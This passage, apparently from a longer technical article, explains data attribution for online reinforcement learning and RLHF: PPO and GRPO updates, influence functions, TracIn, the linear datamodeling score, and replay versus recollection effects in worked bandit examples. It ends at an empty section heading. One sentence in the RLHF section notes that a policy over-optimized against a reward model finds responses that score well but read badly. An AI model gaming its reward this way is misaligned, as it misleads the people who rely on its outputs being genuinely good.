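# Data attribution for online reinforcement learning and RLHF

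## Online reinforcement learning, RLHF and data attribution on a fixed dataset

Data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to samples in its training data. It typically estimates how much each sample raised or lowered the likelihood of a particular output. Researchers use these estimates to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned data and choose better training sets. Most attribution methods come from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples assembled before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. In online reinforcement learning, the training data are the model's own latest actions, so the dataset is not complete until training ends. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT, includes an online stage of this kind.

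### One training round

The model being trained is the policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in each state. In a driving simulator, an action might be to brake. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Online training alternates between collecting data and learning from it. Each cycle is called a training round. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this cycle for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. First, the current policy generates rollouts, each of which is one episode, such as a game or a language model's response to a prompt. The algorithm stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the probability the policy gave to that action. All the records from one round form the rollout buffer.

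Next the algorithm estimates an advantage for each record, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. PPO usually trains a second network, the value function $V(s)$, to predict the reward still to come from a state $s$. The surprise at step $t$ is then

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward received plus the predicted value of the new state, minus the value predicted before the action. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ adds up $\delta_t$ and the surprises after it, with weights that shrink at each step. It inherits any error in the value function, so a bad action can carry a positive advantage.

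The update comes last. The algorithm shuffles the buffer into small batches, takes gradient steps on them, often passing over the whole buffer several times, and then throws the buffer away. The next round starts with fresh rollouts from the updated policy. (Off-policy algorithms keep a replay buffer instead, a long-lived store of experience from many past policies.)

### The PPO and GRPO updates

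Several passes over the same records can push a policy too far. PPO exists to prevent this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the probability of each action under the policy being updated with its probability under the policy that collected the data:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

PPO then maximizes the average over records of

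$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where clipping holds the ratio within a band around 1 and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.10. If the advantage is positive, raising that probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, and from there on the objective is flat. If the advantage is negative, the flat region begins below 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way: a token with negative advantage whose probability has climbed to 0.15 still gets the full push downwards.

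Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while updates with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than random. The clipped objective is flat beyond the clipping limit, so a record there has zero gradient, and any gradient-based attribution method will give it no credit for that step.

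Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipped objective but drops the value function, which for a language model is typically another network of about the policy's own size. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

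When only the finished response receives a reward, every token in it gets the same advantage. Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response would get an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The same correct response therefore has a stronger effect on the policy when more of the other responses are wrong.

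If all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, to avoid dividing by zero. All the advantages are then zero, so the group provides no signal about which answers are better. This happens with prompts the policy always solves or never solves.

The 0-or-1 rewards in this example are the kind used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether the answer is correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO with this kind of reward. Most things people want from a chatbot have no program to check them.

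### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF replaces the checker with a model of human judgement. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to prompts and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

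Then come the preference labels. People saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them, and each ranking yields a comparison for every pair, six for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model learns from these comparisons to give a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. Its loss for one comparison, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, is

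$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first response. The labels themselves are noisy: InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them and PPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that optimizes against it for long enough will find responses that score well and read badly. A penalty therefore ties the policy to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model it started from. The objective is

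$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of about 0.3. The PPO version includes the penalty in the reward at each token, which changes the advantages. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, puts the penalty directly in the loss, so the advantages don't change. Some recent RLVR training, including *AgentMath*, omits the penalty.

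The recipe has also become less fixed in practice. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) keeps the same three stages but notes that language models now supply some of the preference labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR in a longer sequence of training stages. For attribution, the important difference between the stages is where their data come from.

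| Stage | Training data | Fixed before the stage begins? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with written demonstrations | Yes |
| Reward modelling | Pairs of responses with preference labels | Yes, although an earlier policy wrote the responses |
| Policy optimization (RLHF or RLVR) | Prompts | Yes |
| Policy optimization (RLHF or RLVR) | Responses, rewards and advantages | No, the current policy generates them in every round |

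The second row needs a qualification because InstructGPT's developers could collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, train a new reward model and repeat. Each reward model is still trained on a fixed set of labels, but when the process repeats, the new labels depend on the outputs of earlier policies.

### Scoring a sample when the dataset is fixed

Let $D$ be a training set of $n$ samples and $\theta(D)$ the parameters that training on it produces. Attribution explains changes in a target function $f$, such as the log-probability of a particular action. The most direct measure of sample $z_i$'s influence is its leave-one-out effect, which is the change in $f$ when we remove $z_i$ from $D$ and retrain.

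$$\text{LOO}_i = f\big(\theta(D)\big) - f\big(\theta(D \setminus z_i)\big)$$

If a higher $f$ is better, a positive value means that the sample helped. Computing this value for every sample takes $n$ extra training runs, which is infeasible for large models. Most attribution methods therefore estimate an influence score for each sample without those extra runs.

Influence functions, an older tool from robust statistics, estimate the leave-one-out effect from the finished model alone. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. Write $g_i = -\nabla \ell(\theta, z_i)$ for the direction in which a training step on sample $z_i$ moves the parameters, where $\ell$ is the training loss. Then

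$$\text{LOO}_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training set as a whole resists a move in each direction, and its inverse shrinks the sample's push where resistance is high. (Koh and Liang's own score is negative for a helpful sample, since it tracks the change in test loss when the sample gets more weight.)

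The derivation requires a strictly convex loss and parameters exactly at its minimum. The estimate is accurate under those conditions. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that it closely matched the effect of removing samples and retraining. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, and the estimate's accuracy for them is much less certain.

TracIn starts from the training run instead of its end point. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, look at a single gradient step. If step $j$ uses only sample $z_i$ and has learning rate $\eta_j$, it moves the parameters from $\theta_j$ to $\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j + \eta_j g_i(\theta_j)$. A first-order Taylor expansion says how much the target moves with them:

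$$f(\theta_{j+1}) - f(\theta_j) \approx \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot (\theta_{j+1} - \theta_j) = \eta_j\, \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot g_i(\theta_j).$$

Adding this up over all the steps that used the sample gives its score:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i) = \sum_{j\,:\,z_i \text{ used at } j} \eta_j\, \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot g_i(\theta_j).$$

When a step averages over a batch of $b$ samples, each sample gets its own term, divided by $b$. The same formula works for PPO if $g_i$ is the gradient of a record's clipped objective, which training increases, instead of the negative gradient of a loss.

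Suppose a policy has two parameters, the target is the log-probability of some action, and the learning rate is 0.01. Training uses one sample twice. At the first step, the target's gradient is (1, 2) and the sample's is (3, 1). Their inner product is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, which contributes 0.05. At the second, the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −2), so the inner product is −1 and the contribution is −0.01. The TracIn score is the sum, 0.04, which means the sample raised the log-probability by about 0.04, or the probability by about 4%. An influence function would weight the two coordinates by inverse curvature. If the Hessian were diagonal with entries 1 and 10, the first pair of gradients would give 3/1 + 2/10 = 3.2 instead of 5, because the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the second parameter.

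The Taylor step itself seems fairly accurate. On a small network for handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in test loss at each step. The practical version makes a larger approximation by evaluating the gradients at only a few saved checkpoints. Results from a checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full calculation better than results from the last one, because gradients late in training are small.

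TracIn and leave-one-out also measure different things. If a training set contains two copies of an influential example, both may have leave-one-out effects near zero, because the other copy remains when one is deleted. TracIn instead scores each copy by the change in loss it caused during the actual run. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn, which is reasonable for explaining a particular run but less so for predicting the effect of deleting an example.

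*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) proposed Data Shapley, which measures how much performance changes when a sample is added to a subset of the other samples, and values the sample by a weighted average of these changes over all possible subsets.

### Testing the scores

Pruthi and colleagues tested how well TracIn finds mislabeled images. They gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 a wrong label and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for the two rival methods. This result is useful, but it gives little evidence about whether the scores predict what happens when the data change.

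The linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), directly tests how well influence scores predict the results of retraining on subsets of the data. To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and train a new model on each. For each subset, they measure the target function on the retrained model and predict its value by summing the influence scores of the samples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the measured and predicted values, averaged over many targets. For example, if the influence scores rank four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the retrained models rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. If the influence scores are unrelated to the outcomes, the average correlation is about zero.

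Researchers adopted the LDS as the usual test because it needs no human judgement of which samples look relevant, works for any kind of model and measures a causal effect. Park and colleagues found that, on neural networks for images and text, influence functions and TracIn predicted the results of retraining significantly worse than their own method, TRAK, which approximates the network with a simpler model before computing scores. A method that spots wrong labels well can evidently still be mediocre at predicting what a different training set would produce.

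An LDS still needs careful reading, because two training runs on the same subset differ by chance. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares this noise with the variation that comes from the choice of subset. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, the noise variance was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. By the paper's formula for Pearson correlation, even perfect predictions would then reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with five training runs per subset, and 0.48 with one. For a language model on a question-answering task, the ratio was 0.19, so noise lowers the correlation only slightly. The same uncorrected LDS can therefore reflect quite different accuracy on two tasks. The paper gives a correction that estimates the noise from as few as two runs per subset.

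Adding scores also leaves out interactions between samples, as with the duplicated example above. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a nonlinear predictor of retraining outcomes with a rank correlation of 0.738. When the same predictor was reduced to one score per sample, its LDS was 0.386. A low LDS can therefore reflect the limits of additive scores as well as errors in estimating them.

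### The assumption behind the methods

All of these tools assume that removing a sample leaves the other data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) identifies this assumption as common to influence functions, TracIn and Data Shapley. In the leave-one-out formula, $D \setminus z_i$ is the original dataset with one item missing. Influence functions rely on the same assumption when they use a Hessian computed over a known training set. TracIn follows the parameters through training, but it attributes to a sample only the steps that used it and has no term for changes in the data that later steps train on. Data Shapley and the LDS both involve retraining on subsets, so they need an existing dataset to draw from.

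The assumption of a fixed dataset holds in supervised fine-tuning and in training a single reward model. It fails in policy optimization, where a sample changes the policy and, through it, the data that come later. In GRPO, removing a sample also changes how the other responses in its group train the policy within the same round. For example, if we delete one of the two correct responses from a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 and recompute the advantages, the remaining correct response goes from +1 to about +1.41 and the two wrong ones go from −1 to about −0.71, although their texts are unchanged. In later rounds, the texts change too. If a developer removes a record from round 3 and reruns the training, a different policy enters round 4 and writes different responses to the same prompts.

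## How one sample affects both the policy and the data collected later

A developer who removes a record from round 3 and reruns training from there can either train the changed policy on the responses the original policy wrote in later rounds, or let the changed policy write its own responses and train on those. This choice doesn't arise with a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, the two reruns usually produce different policies, and the record can appear to have helped in one but not in the other.

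Rege defines a separate quantity for each rerun. The replay effect is the change in the target function when the changed learner trains on the original log. The name is unrelated to the replay buffer of off-policy algorithms. Collecting new data instead gives the recollection effect, which Rege calls conditional intervention.

### Removing one occurrence

The effects on the policy and on later data are properties of an occurrence, which is one use of one sample at one point in a particular training run. The same prompt and response may appear in round 3, when the policy rarely solves the problem, and again in round 300, when it nearly always does. These two occurrences will have different effects because the policy has changed between them.

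In Rege's model, a learner in state $\theta_t$ collects some data $z_t$ in round $t$ and then updates, with a weight $w_t$ that scales the update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t, z_t, w_t).$$

In an ordinary run, every weight is 1. Setting $w_t = 0$ removes the update from round $t$ but leaves the action and reward in the history. This is a narrower change than having the learner act differently in that round.

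Everything up to and including round $t$ stays as it happened, because the weight only matters after $z_t$ has arrived. Fixing the later rounds too would prevent the changed learner from collecting different data, so recollection would reduce to replay. If only the rounds before $t$ were fixed, $z_t$ might not occur, and the answer would be an average over everything round $t$ could have produced.

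A recollection effect is therefore an expectation over the futures that could follow round $t$, while a replay effect is specific to one logged future. To compare them, Rege defines the expected replay effect as the average replay effect over the futures that the original learner could have encountered.

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained an agent in the CARLA driving simulator that keeps a table of values, one for each action in each state. They logged every update and replayed the log with chosen updates left out. In one state, the agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on. They traced this choice to a single update from training episode 435, in which driving straight on had taken the car off the road. Without that update, the agent preferred to drive straight on. They examined 47 such decisions, and by removing a small group of bad experiences, or just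 their penalties, they could switch 46 of them to the action of a policy that went on to fail. The median group contained one experience.

These calculations are exact for the fixed log but, as Irfan and colleagues note, they don't model how retraining would change the agent's exploration. An agent that had not learned from episode 435 would have been more likely to try the same move again. It might well have left the road and learned the lesson a few episodes later. The recollection effect of the update could then be small even though its replay effect changes the decision.

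### A two-round bandit

A small example shows where the numbers come from. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses between arms, like the levers of a slot machine, and each arm pays a reward. Here arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 0 always pays 0. The policy is a single number $p_t$, the probability of pulling arm 1, and it starts at 0.5. After pulling an arm and receiving reward $R_t$, the learner applies the update that Rege uses, which changes the logit of the policy, $\text{logit}(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$, by

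$$\text{logit}(p_{t+1}) - \text{logit}(p_t) = \begin{cases} +\,\eta\, w_t R_t / p_t & \text{after a pull of arm 1,} \\ -\,\eta\, w_t R_t / (1-p_t) & \text{after a pull of arm 0.} \end{cases}$$

The step size $\eta$ is 0.5. The update is divided by the probability of the chosen arm, so a rewarded arm gets a larger update if the policy rarely chooses it. A reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged.

In round 1 the learner pulls arm 1 and receives a reward of 1. This raises the logit from 0 to 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the probability of pulling arm 1 in round 2 is $p_2 = 0.731$. If the learner pulls arm 1 again, the logit rises by another 0.5/0.731 = 0.684 and the final probability is 0.843. If it pulls arm 0, it receives no reward and the probability stays at 0.731. The expected final probability is 0.8132.

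If we remove the first update, the learner enters round 2 with $p_2 = 0.5$.

| Arm pulled in round 2 | Chance of this pull, original run | Chance of this pull, update removed | Final probability of arm 1, original run | Final probability of arm 1, update removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.843 | 0.731 |
| Arm 0 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.500 |

For replay, the pull in round 2 stays as it was. Removing the first update lowers the final probability by 0.112 if that pull was arm 1 and by 0.231 if it was arm 0. Weighting these by the original chances gives an expected replay effect of

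$$0.731 \times (-0.112) + 0.269 \times (-0.231) \approx -0.144.$$

To measure the recollection effect, we let the changed learner make its own pull in round 2, picking each arm with probability 0.5. Its expected final probability is 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6155. The recollection effect is this value minus the original 0.8132, or about −0.198.

The gap of −0.053 is the sampling effect. Without the first update, the learner is less likely to pull arm 1 in round 2 and collect a second reward to learn from. The chance of that pull falls by 0.231, and the pull would raise the changed learner's final probability by 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231, so the product is 0.053. Both effects are negative because removing the update lowers the final probability, so they would be positive as influence scores. Replay would understate the update's benefit by about a quarter.

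### Splitting the effect in two

Rege's first theorem states this split in general, for small changes in the weight. Let $w_t = 1 + \epsilon$, so that $\epsilon = -1$ is full removal, and define influence as the derivative of the expected target with respect to $\epsilon$ at zero. Write $h$ for the history through round $t$ and $c$ for a continuation, meaning one possible sequence of later data. $Q_\epsilon(c \mid h)$ is the probability that the changed learner collects $c$, and $F_\epsilon(c)$ is the target's final value if it does. The expected target is the sum of $Q_\epsilon(c \mid h)\,F_\epsilon(c)$ over all continuations, and the product rule gives

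$$I^{\text{rec}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big(I^{\text{rep}} \mid h\big) + \sum_c \dot Q(c \mid h)\, F_0(c),$$

where $\dot Q$ is the derivative of $Q_\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$. The first term keeps the probabilities of later data fixed and changes what the learner makes of them. The sum keeps the outcomes fixed and changes which data the learner is likely to meet.

In the bandit, increasing the weight of the first update raises $p_2$ at a rate of 0.197. The expected replay influence is 0.132. The sampling term is 0.197 × (0.843 − 0.731) = 0.022, so the recollection influence is 0.154. Using these derivatives to predict the effects of full removal gives −0.132 and −0.154, while the true values are −0.144 and −0.198. In this example, the first-order approximation is much worse for the sampling effect than for replay.

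The derivative does have one advantage, which is that it splits in only one way. The −0.053 above comes from changing the learner first and the data afterwards. If we change the data first, they account for −0.026 and the learner for the remaining −0.172. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, who named the optimization effect and the sampling effect, describe the two as generally entangled. (They found a negligible sampling effect in two simulated robotics tasks and a useful one in a small grid world.)

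Probabilities always add up to 1, so the values of $\dot Q$ add up to 0, and subtracting a constant from every $F_0(c)$ leaves the sampling term unchanged. The term therefore behaves like a covariance between the change in a continuation's probability and the final value it leads to. It is zero when the later data don't depend on the learner, as with a fixed dataset. It is also zero when every continuation leads to the same final value, even if the sample changes the later data a great deal.

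Hu and colleagues limited their method to a single training round partly because sampling is random and not differentiable. The theorem avoids this problem by differentiating the probability of each continuation instead of the sampled data, as policy-gradient algorithms do. The remaining difficulty is finding how those probabilities respond.

### Why complete replay information is not enough

Replays alone are not enough to infer the sampling effect, however many a researcher runs. Rege's second theorem is that even a replay oracle does not determine the recollection effect. This oracle is the best possible case, in which the researcher knows the original probability of every continuation and the value the target would end at for every continuation and every weight.

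The proof constructs a family of two-round environments that differ only in a number $\gamma$. After round 1, the learner's state is $\epsilon$, the change in the weight. Round 2 produces a 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\epsilon)$ and a 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. That outcome becomes the learner's final state, which is also the target.

In the original run $\epsilon = 0$, so round 2 is a fair coin toss whatever the value of $\gamma$. Fixing the outcome of the toss also fixes the final value, so reweighting the first update has no effect. Every environment in the family therefore has the same replay oracle, and every replay effect is zero. The recollection influence, however, is $\gamma/4$. If we remove the first update, the expected final value falls from 0.5 to 0.018 when $\gamma = 4$ and rises to 0.982 when $\gamma = -4$. A researcher who had the whole replay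 oracle could not tell whether the update was very helpful or very harmful.

The oracle lacks $\dot Q$, the response of the data distribution to a changed learner. Neither more logs from the original learner nor more accurate gradients can supply it. However, the theorem covers environments in general and doesn't establish how large replay's error is in a typical training run.

### When logged data are enough

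Researchers often know more about the environment than the theorem allows for. Suppose each round consists of a context $x$ (such as a prompt), an action $a$ and a reward $r$, and that the learner's state affects only the choice of action. The probability of a round's data is then

$$D_s(x \mid \text{history})\; \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\; P_s(r \mid x, a, \text{history}),$$

and only the middle factor contains $\theta$. Earlier actions may still affect later contexts and rewards, since they are part of the history.

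Now divide the probability of a continuation under the changed learner by its probability under the original one. The unknown factors $D_s$ and $P_s$ cancel, which leaves a product of policy ratios:

$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}.$$

Here $\theta'_s$ is the state that the changed learner reaches in round $s$ when it trains on the same continuation, and $T$ is the last round. Anyone who has the policy and the update rule can compute both states. The expected target under recollection is then an average over the original learner's data:

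$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\big(F'(c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\big(\Lambda(c)\, F'(c)\big),$$

with $F'(c)$ the changed learner's final value. This is importance weighting, which counts a continuation more heavily if the changed learner would have produced it more often.

In the bandit, the ratio is 0.5/0.731 = 0.684 for a round-2 pull of arm 1 and 0.5/0.269 = 1.859 for arm 0. The weighted average is

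$$0.731 \times 0.684 \times 0.731 + 0.269 \times 1.859 \times 0.5 \approx 0.6155,$$

the same value that recollection gave, without any new pulls.

The identity requires overlap, meaning the original learner must have had some chance of producing every continuation the changed learner could produce. A policy that always takes the action it ranks highest fails this condition because its log contains no examples of the alternatives. The researcher must also be able to work out the changed learner's target from the logged distribution.

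The action-only condition seems reasonable for much of RLHF. If the prompts come from a fixed list and a frozen reward model scores the responses, the learner affects the data only through what it writes. The condition fails if, for example, someone runs unlogged tests on the current model and uses the results to choose the next prompts, because the prompts then depend on the learner in a way that the log doesn't capture. Rege shows that unknown dependence in either the contexts or the rewards is enough to make the recollection effect unrecoverable. The argument uses the same $\gamma$ environments and treats the coin toss as a context or as a reward.

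Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the distribution of logs, and a training run supplies only one log. Estimating the 0.6155 from a single run of the bandit gives 0.500 if round 2 pulled arm 1 and 0.930 if it pulled arm 0. These estimates average to 0.6155 over repeated runs, but neither equals it. With more rounds, $\Lambda$ has more factors and its variance tends to grow, much as importance ratios become unstable over the many tokens of a long response.

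### When the two effects have opposite signs

In the bandit above, replay gave the right direction but the wrong size. Rege proves that it can also give the wrong direction. The proof uses the same update rule and two rounds, but arm 0 yields a reward almost as often as arm 1, and the second step is large.

The probability of pulling arm 1 starts at 0.25, and the first step size is $(\log 3)/4$, or about 0.275. In round 1, the learner pulls arm 1, which always gives a reward of 1, and the update raises the probability to exactly 0.5. Rege shows that for any second step size above 1, if arm 0 gives a reward often enough, the expected replay influence of the first update is negative and its recollection influence is positive.

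Suppose the second step size is 1.5 and arm 0 gives a reward 90% of the time. If round 2 pulls arm 1, the logit rises by 1.5/0.5 = 3 and the final probability of arm 1 is 0.953. A slightly stronger first update would have raised the probability of arm 1 before round 2. But the second update divides by that probability, so it would have been smaller, and with a step size above 1 this reduction outweighs the initial increase. Similarly, when round 2 pulls arm 0 and gets a reward, a higher probability of arm 1 makes the update towards arm 0 larger, which again outweighs the initial increase. The increase remains only when arm 0 is pulled and gives no reward, which happens 5% of the time. The expected replay influence over these cases is −0.010.

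Recollection also accounts for how the first update changes the learner's choice in round 2. A stronger first update makes the learner more likely to pull arm 1, and the final probability of arm 1 is 0.953 after that pull, compared with an average of 0.093 after a pull of arm 0. This sampling term is +0.236, which brings the recollection influence to +0.226. Removing the first update entirely also reverses the sign between the two methods, raising the final probability of arm 1 by 0.006 in expected replay but lowering it by 0.227 under recollection. A developer who filtered data by replay would discard an update that helped the learner settle on the better arm.

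In Rege's informal explanation, the learner pulls the worse arm, receives a zero reward and corrects itself. Under this update rule a zero reward changes nothing, so that event has no influence of either kind. The proof instead depends on the rewarded pull of arm 1.

The example needs steps so large that a single pull moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.95 or 0.05. PPO's clipping is meant to discourage changes of that size, so a reversal is less likely to happen this way in ordinary PPO training, although clipping doesn't rule one out over many rounds.

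### Small steps and truncated recollection

With small steps the disagreement shrinks quickly. For the two-armed bandit, suppose that the probability of arm 1 stays between $b$ and $1-b$, that no step size exceeds $b/(1-b)$, and that the target changes at a rate of at most $M$ as that probability changes. Rege then proves that

$$\big|I^{\text{rec}} - \mathbb{E}(I^{\text{rep}})\big| \le \frac{M\,(T-t)}{16\,b^3}\; \eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T} \eta_u .$$

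If all the step sizes equal $\eta$, the gap is of order $\eta^2$. The reweighted update changes the later policies by an amount proportional to $\eta$, so the probabilities of the later data also change in proportion to $\eta$. The effect those data can have on the policy is also proportional to $\eta$, and the sampling effect is the product of this effect and the change in probabilities.

Reducing the step size in the first bandit from 0.5 to 0.05 changes the expected replay effect of removing the first update from −0.144 to −0.024, and the sampling effect from −0.053 to −0.0006. The sampling effect falls from more than a third of the replay effect to less than 3% of it.

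Real training uses many steps when the steps are small. With a constant step size, the bound grows with the square of the number of rounds left, so halving the step size and doubling the number of rounds leaves the bound unchanged. The bound is also loose. With $b = 0.1$, $M = 1$, a step size of 0.01 and 100 rounds left, it is 62.5, which is useless when the target is a probability. The result is for a two-armed bandit, so applying it to a neural network is an extrapolation.

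A compromise between replay and full recollection is to let the later data respond for a limited time. In depth-$L$ truncation, the changed learner affects which data arrive for the next $L$ rounds. After that, the data follow the probabilities that the original learner would have had, although the changed learner continues to train on them until the end. Setting $L = 0$ gives expected replay, and setting $L = T - t$ gives full recollection. The truncation error is exactly the sum of the sampling effects from the rounds left out, and Rege bounds it by

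$$\big|I^{\text{rec}} - I^{(L)}\big| \le B \sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} \kappa_s\, \Delta_s \prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1} \rho_u .$$

$B$ bounds how far reweighting the update moves the learner's state, and $\rho_u$ bounds the factor by which the update in round $u$ scales the resulting difference in state. The sensitivity $\kappa_s$ measures how much a difference in state changes the data distribution in round $s$. $\Delta_s$ is the range of expected final values that the data from round $s$ can lead to.

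The required depth depends strongly on $\rho_u$. Suppose $B = 0.1$, $\kappa_s = 1$ and $\Delta_s = 0.5$ in every round, with 100 rounds to go, and we want an error of at most 0.01. If each update halves the difference ($\rho_u = 0.5$), a depth of 4 is enough. If each update shrinks it by only a fifth ($\rho_u = 0.8$), the depth has to be 15. If the difference never shrinks, the bound guarantees this error only when all 100 rounds are recollected. A short attribution window is therefore safe when the effects of small disturbances fade during training, which is hard to establish for a large network.

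### What each method asks

Much of the apparent disagreement between attribution methods arises because they measure different things. Rege classifies methods by what they perturb, what happens to the later data, and what they measure. These properties are independent of one another, and methods with similar names can differ in them.

"Leave-one-out" can mean several things. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) removes a data point from one training iteration and tracks the effects through the rest of the run, with the data source fixed. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, remove one stored experience from a replay buffer and retrain the agent on the rest of the same buffer, even though an agent without that experience might have filled the buffer differently. Liu and colleagues remove one use of a sample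 from one batch and include the resulting changes in later rollouts. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, ask how removing a training example would affect the final training reward. An example may appear many times during training, so its score can combine helpful and harmful occurrences.

The PPO data filters from Hu and colleagues and from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) both take inner products of gradients within the current rollout buffer. Hu and colleagues' single-round scores measure how a record affects the probability of an action or a stand-in for expected return. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* instead scores whole episodes by whether they push the model towards a set of solutions that people prefer. A correct answer reached by an unusual route could score well by the first measure and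 badly by the second.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) estimates the influence of whole prompts using responses collected beforehand instead of new ones from the current policy.

| Work | What it perturbs | What happens to later data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rege | One occurrence | The changed learner collects them afresh | Any function of the final learner |
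| *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* | One use of a data point | Unchanged | Validation loss of the final model |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | One stored experience | The rest of the buffer stays the same | Losses, returns or errors in value estimates |
| Irfan and colleagues | Chosen updates, or only their penalties | The log stays the same | The agent's choices and driving success |
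| Liu and colleagues | One use of a sample in a batch | Later rollouts may change | A stand-in for the final policy's return |
| Hu and colleagues | One record in the current buffer | Outside the window of one round | Probability of an action, or a stand-in for return |
| Shu and colleagues | One episode in the current buffer | Outside the window of one update | Loss on solutions that people prefer |
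| *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* | One prompt | Responses collected beforehand stand in for new ones | Performance on held-out prompts |
| Tan and colleagues | One training example | Approximated by tracing back through the original training | Final training reward |

A method's definition and its estimator can also differ in whether they account for changes in the data collected later. Liu and colleagues define a leave-one-out quantity that is a recollection effect, but the one of their two estimators that needs less computation drops the sampling term and so approximates replay. An earlier workshop paper from the same group defined its leave-one-out effect with the later buffers fixed, so Rege classifies that version as replay.

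## What attribution costs in samples and compute

Measuring a recollection effect directly takes new data as well as a new training run. Measuring a replay effect takes no new data, and one extra run per sample is enough if the replay also repeats the original batch order and random numbers. Hu and colleagues ruled out retraining for online reinforcement learning because of the resources it requires.

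### Retraining without each record

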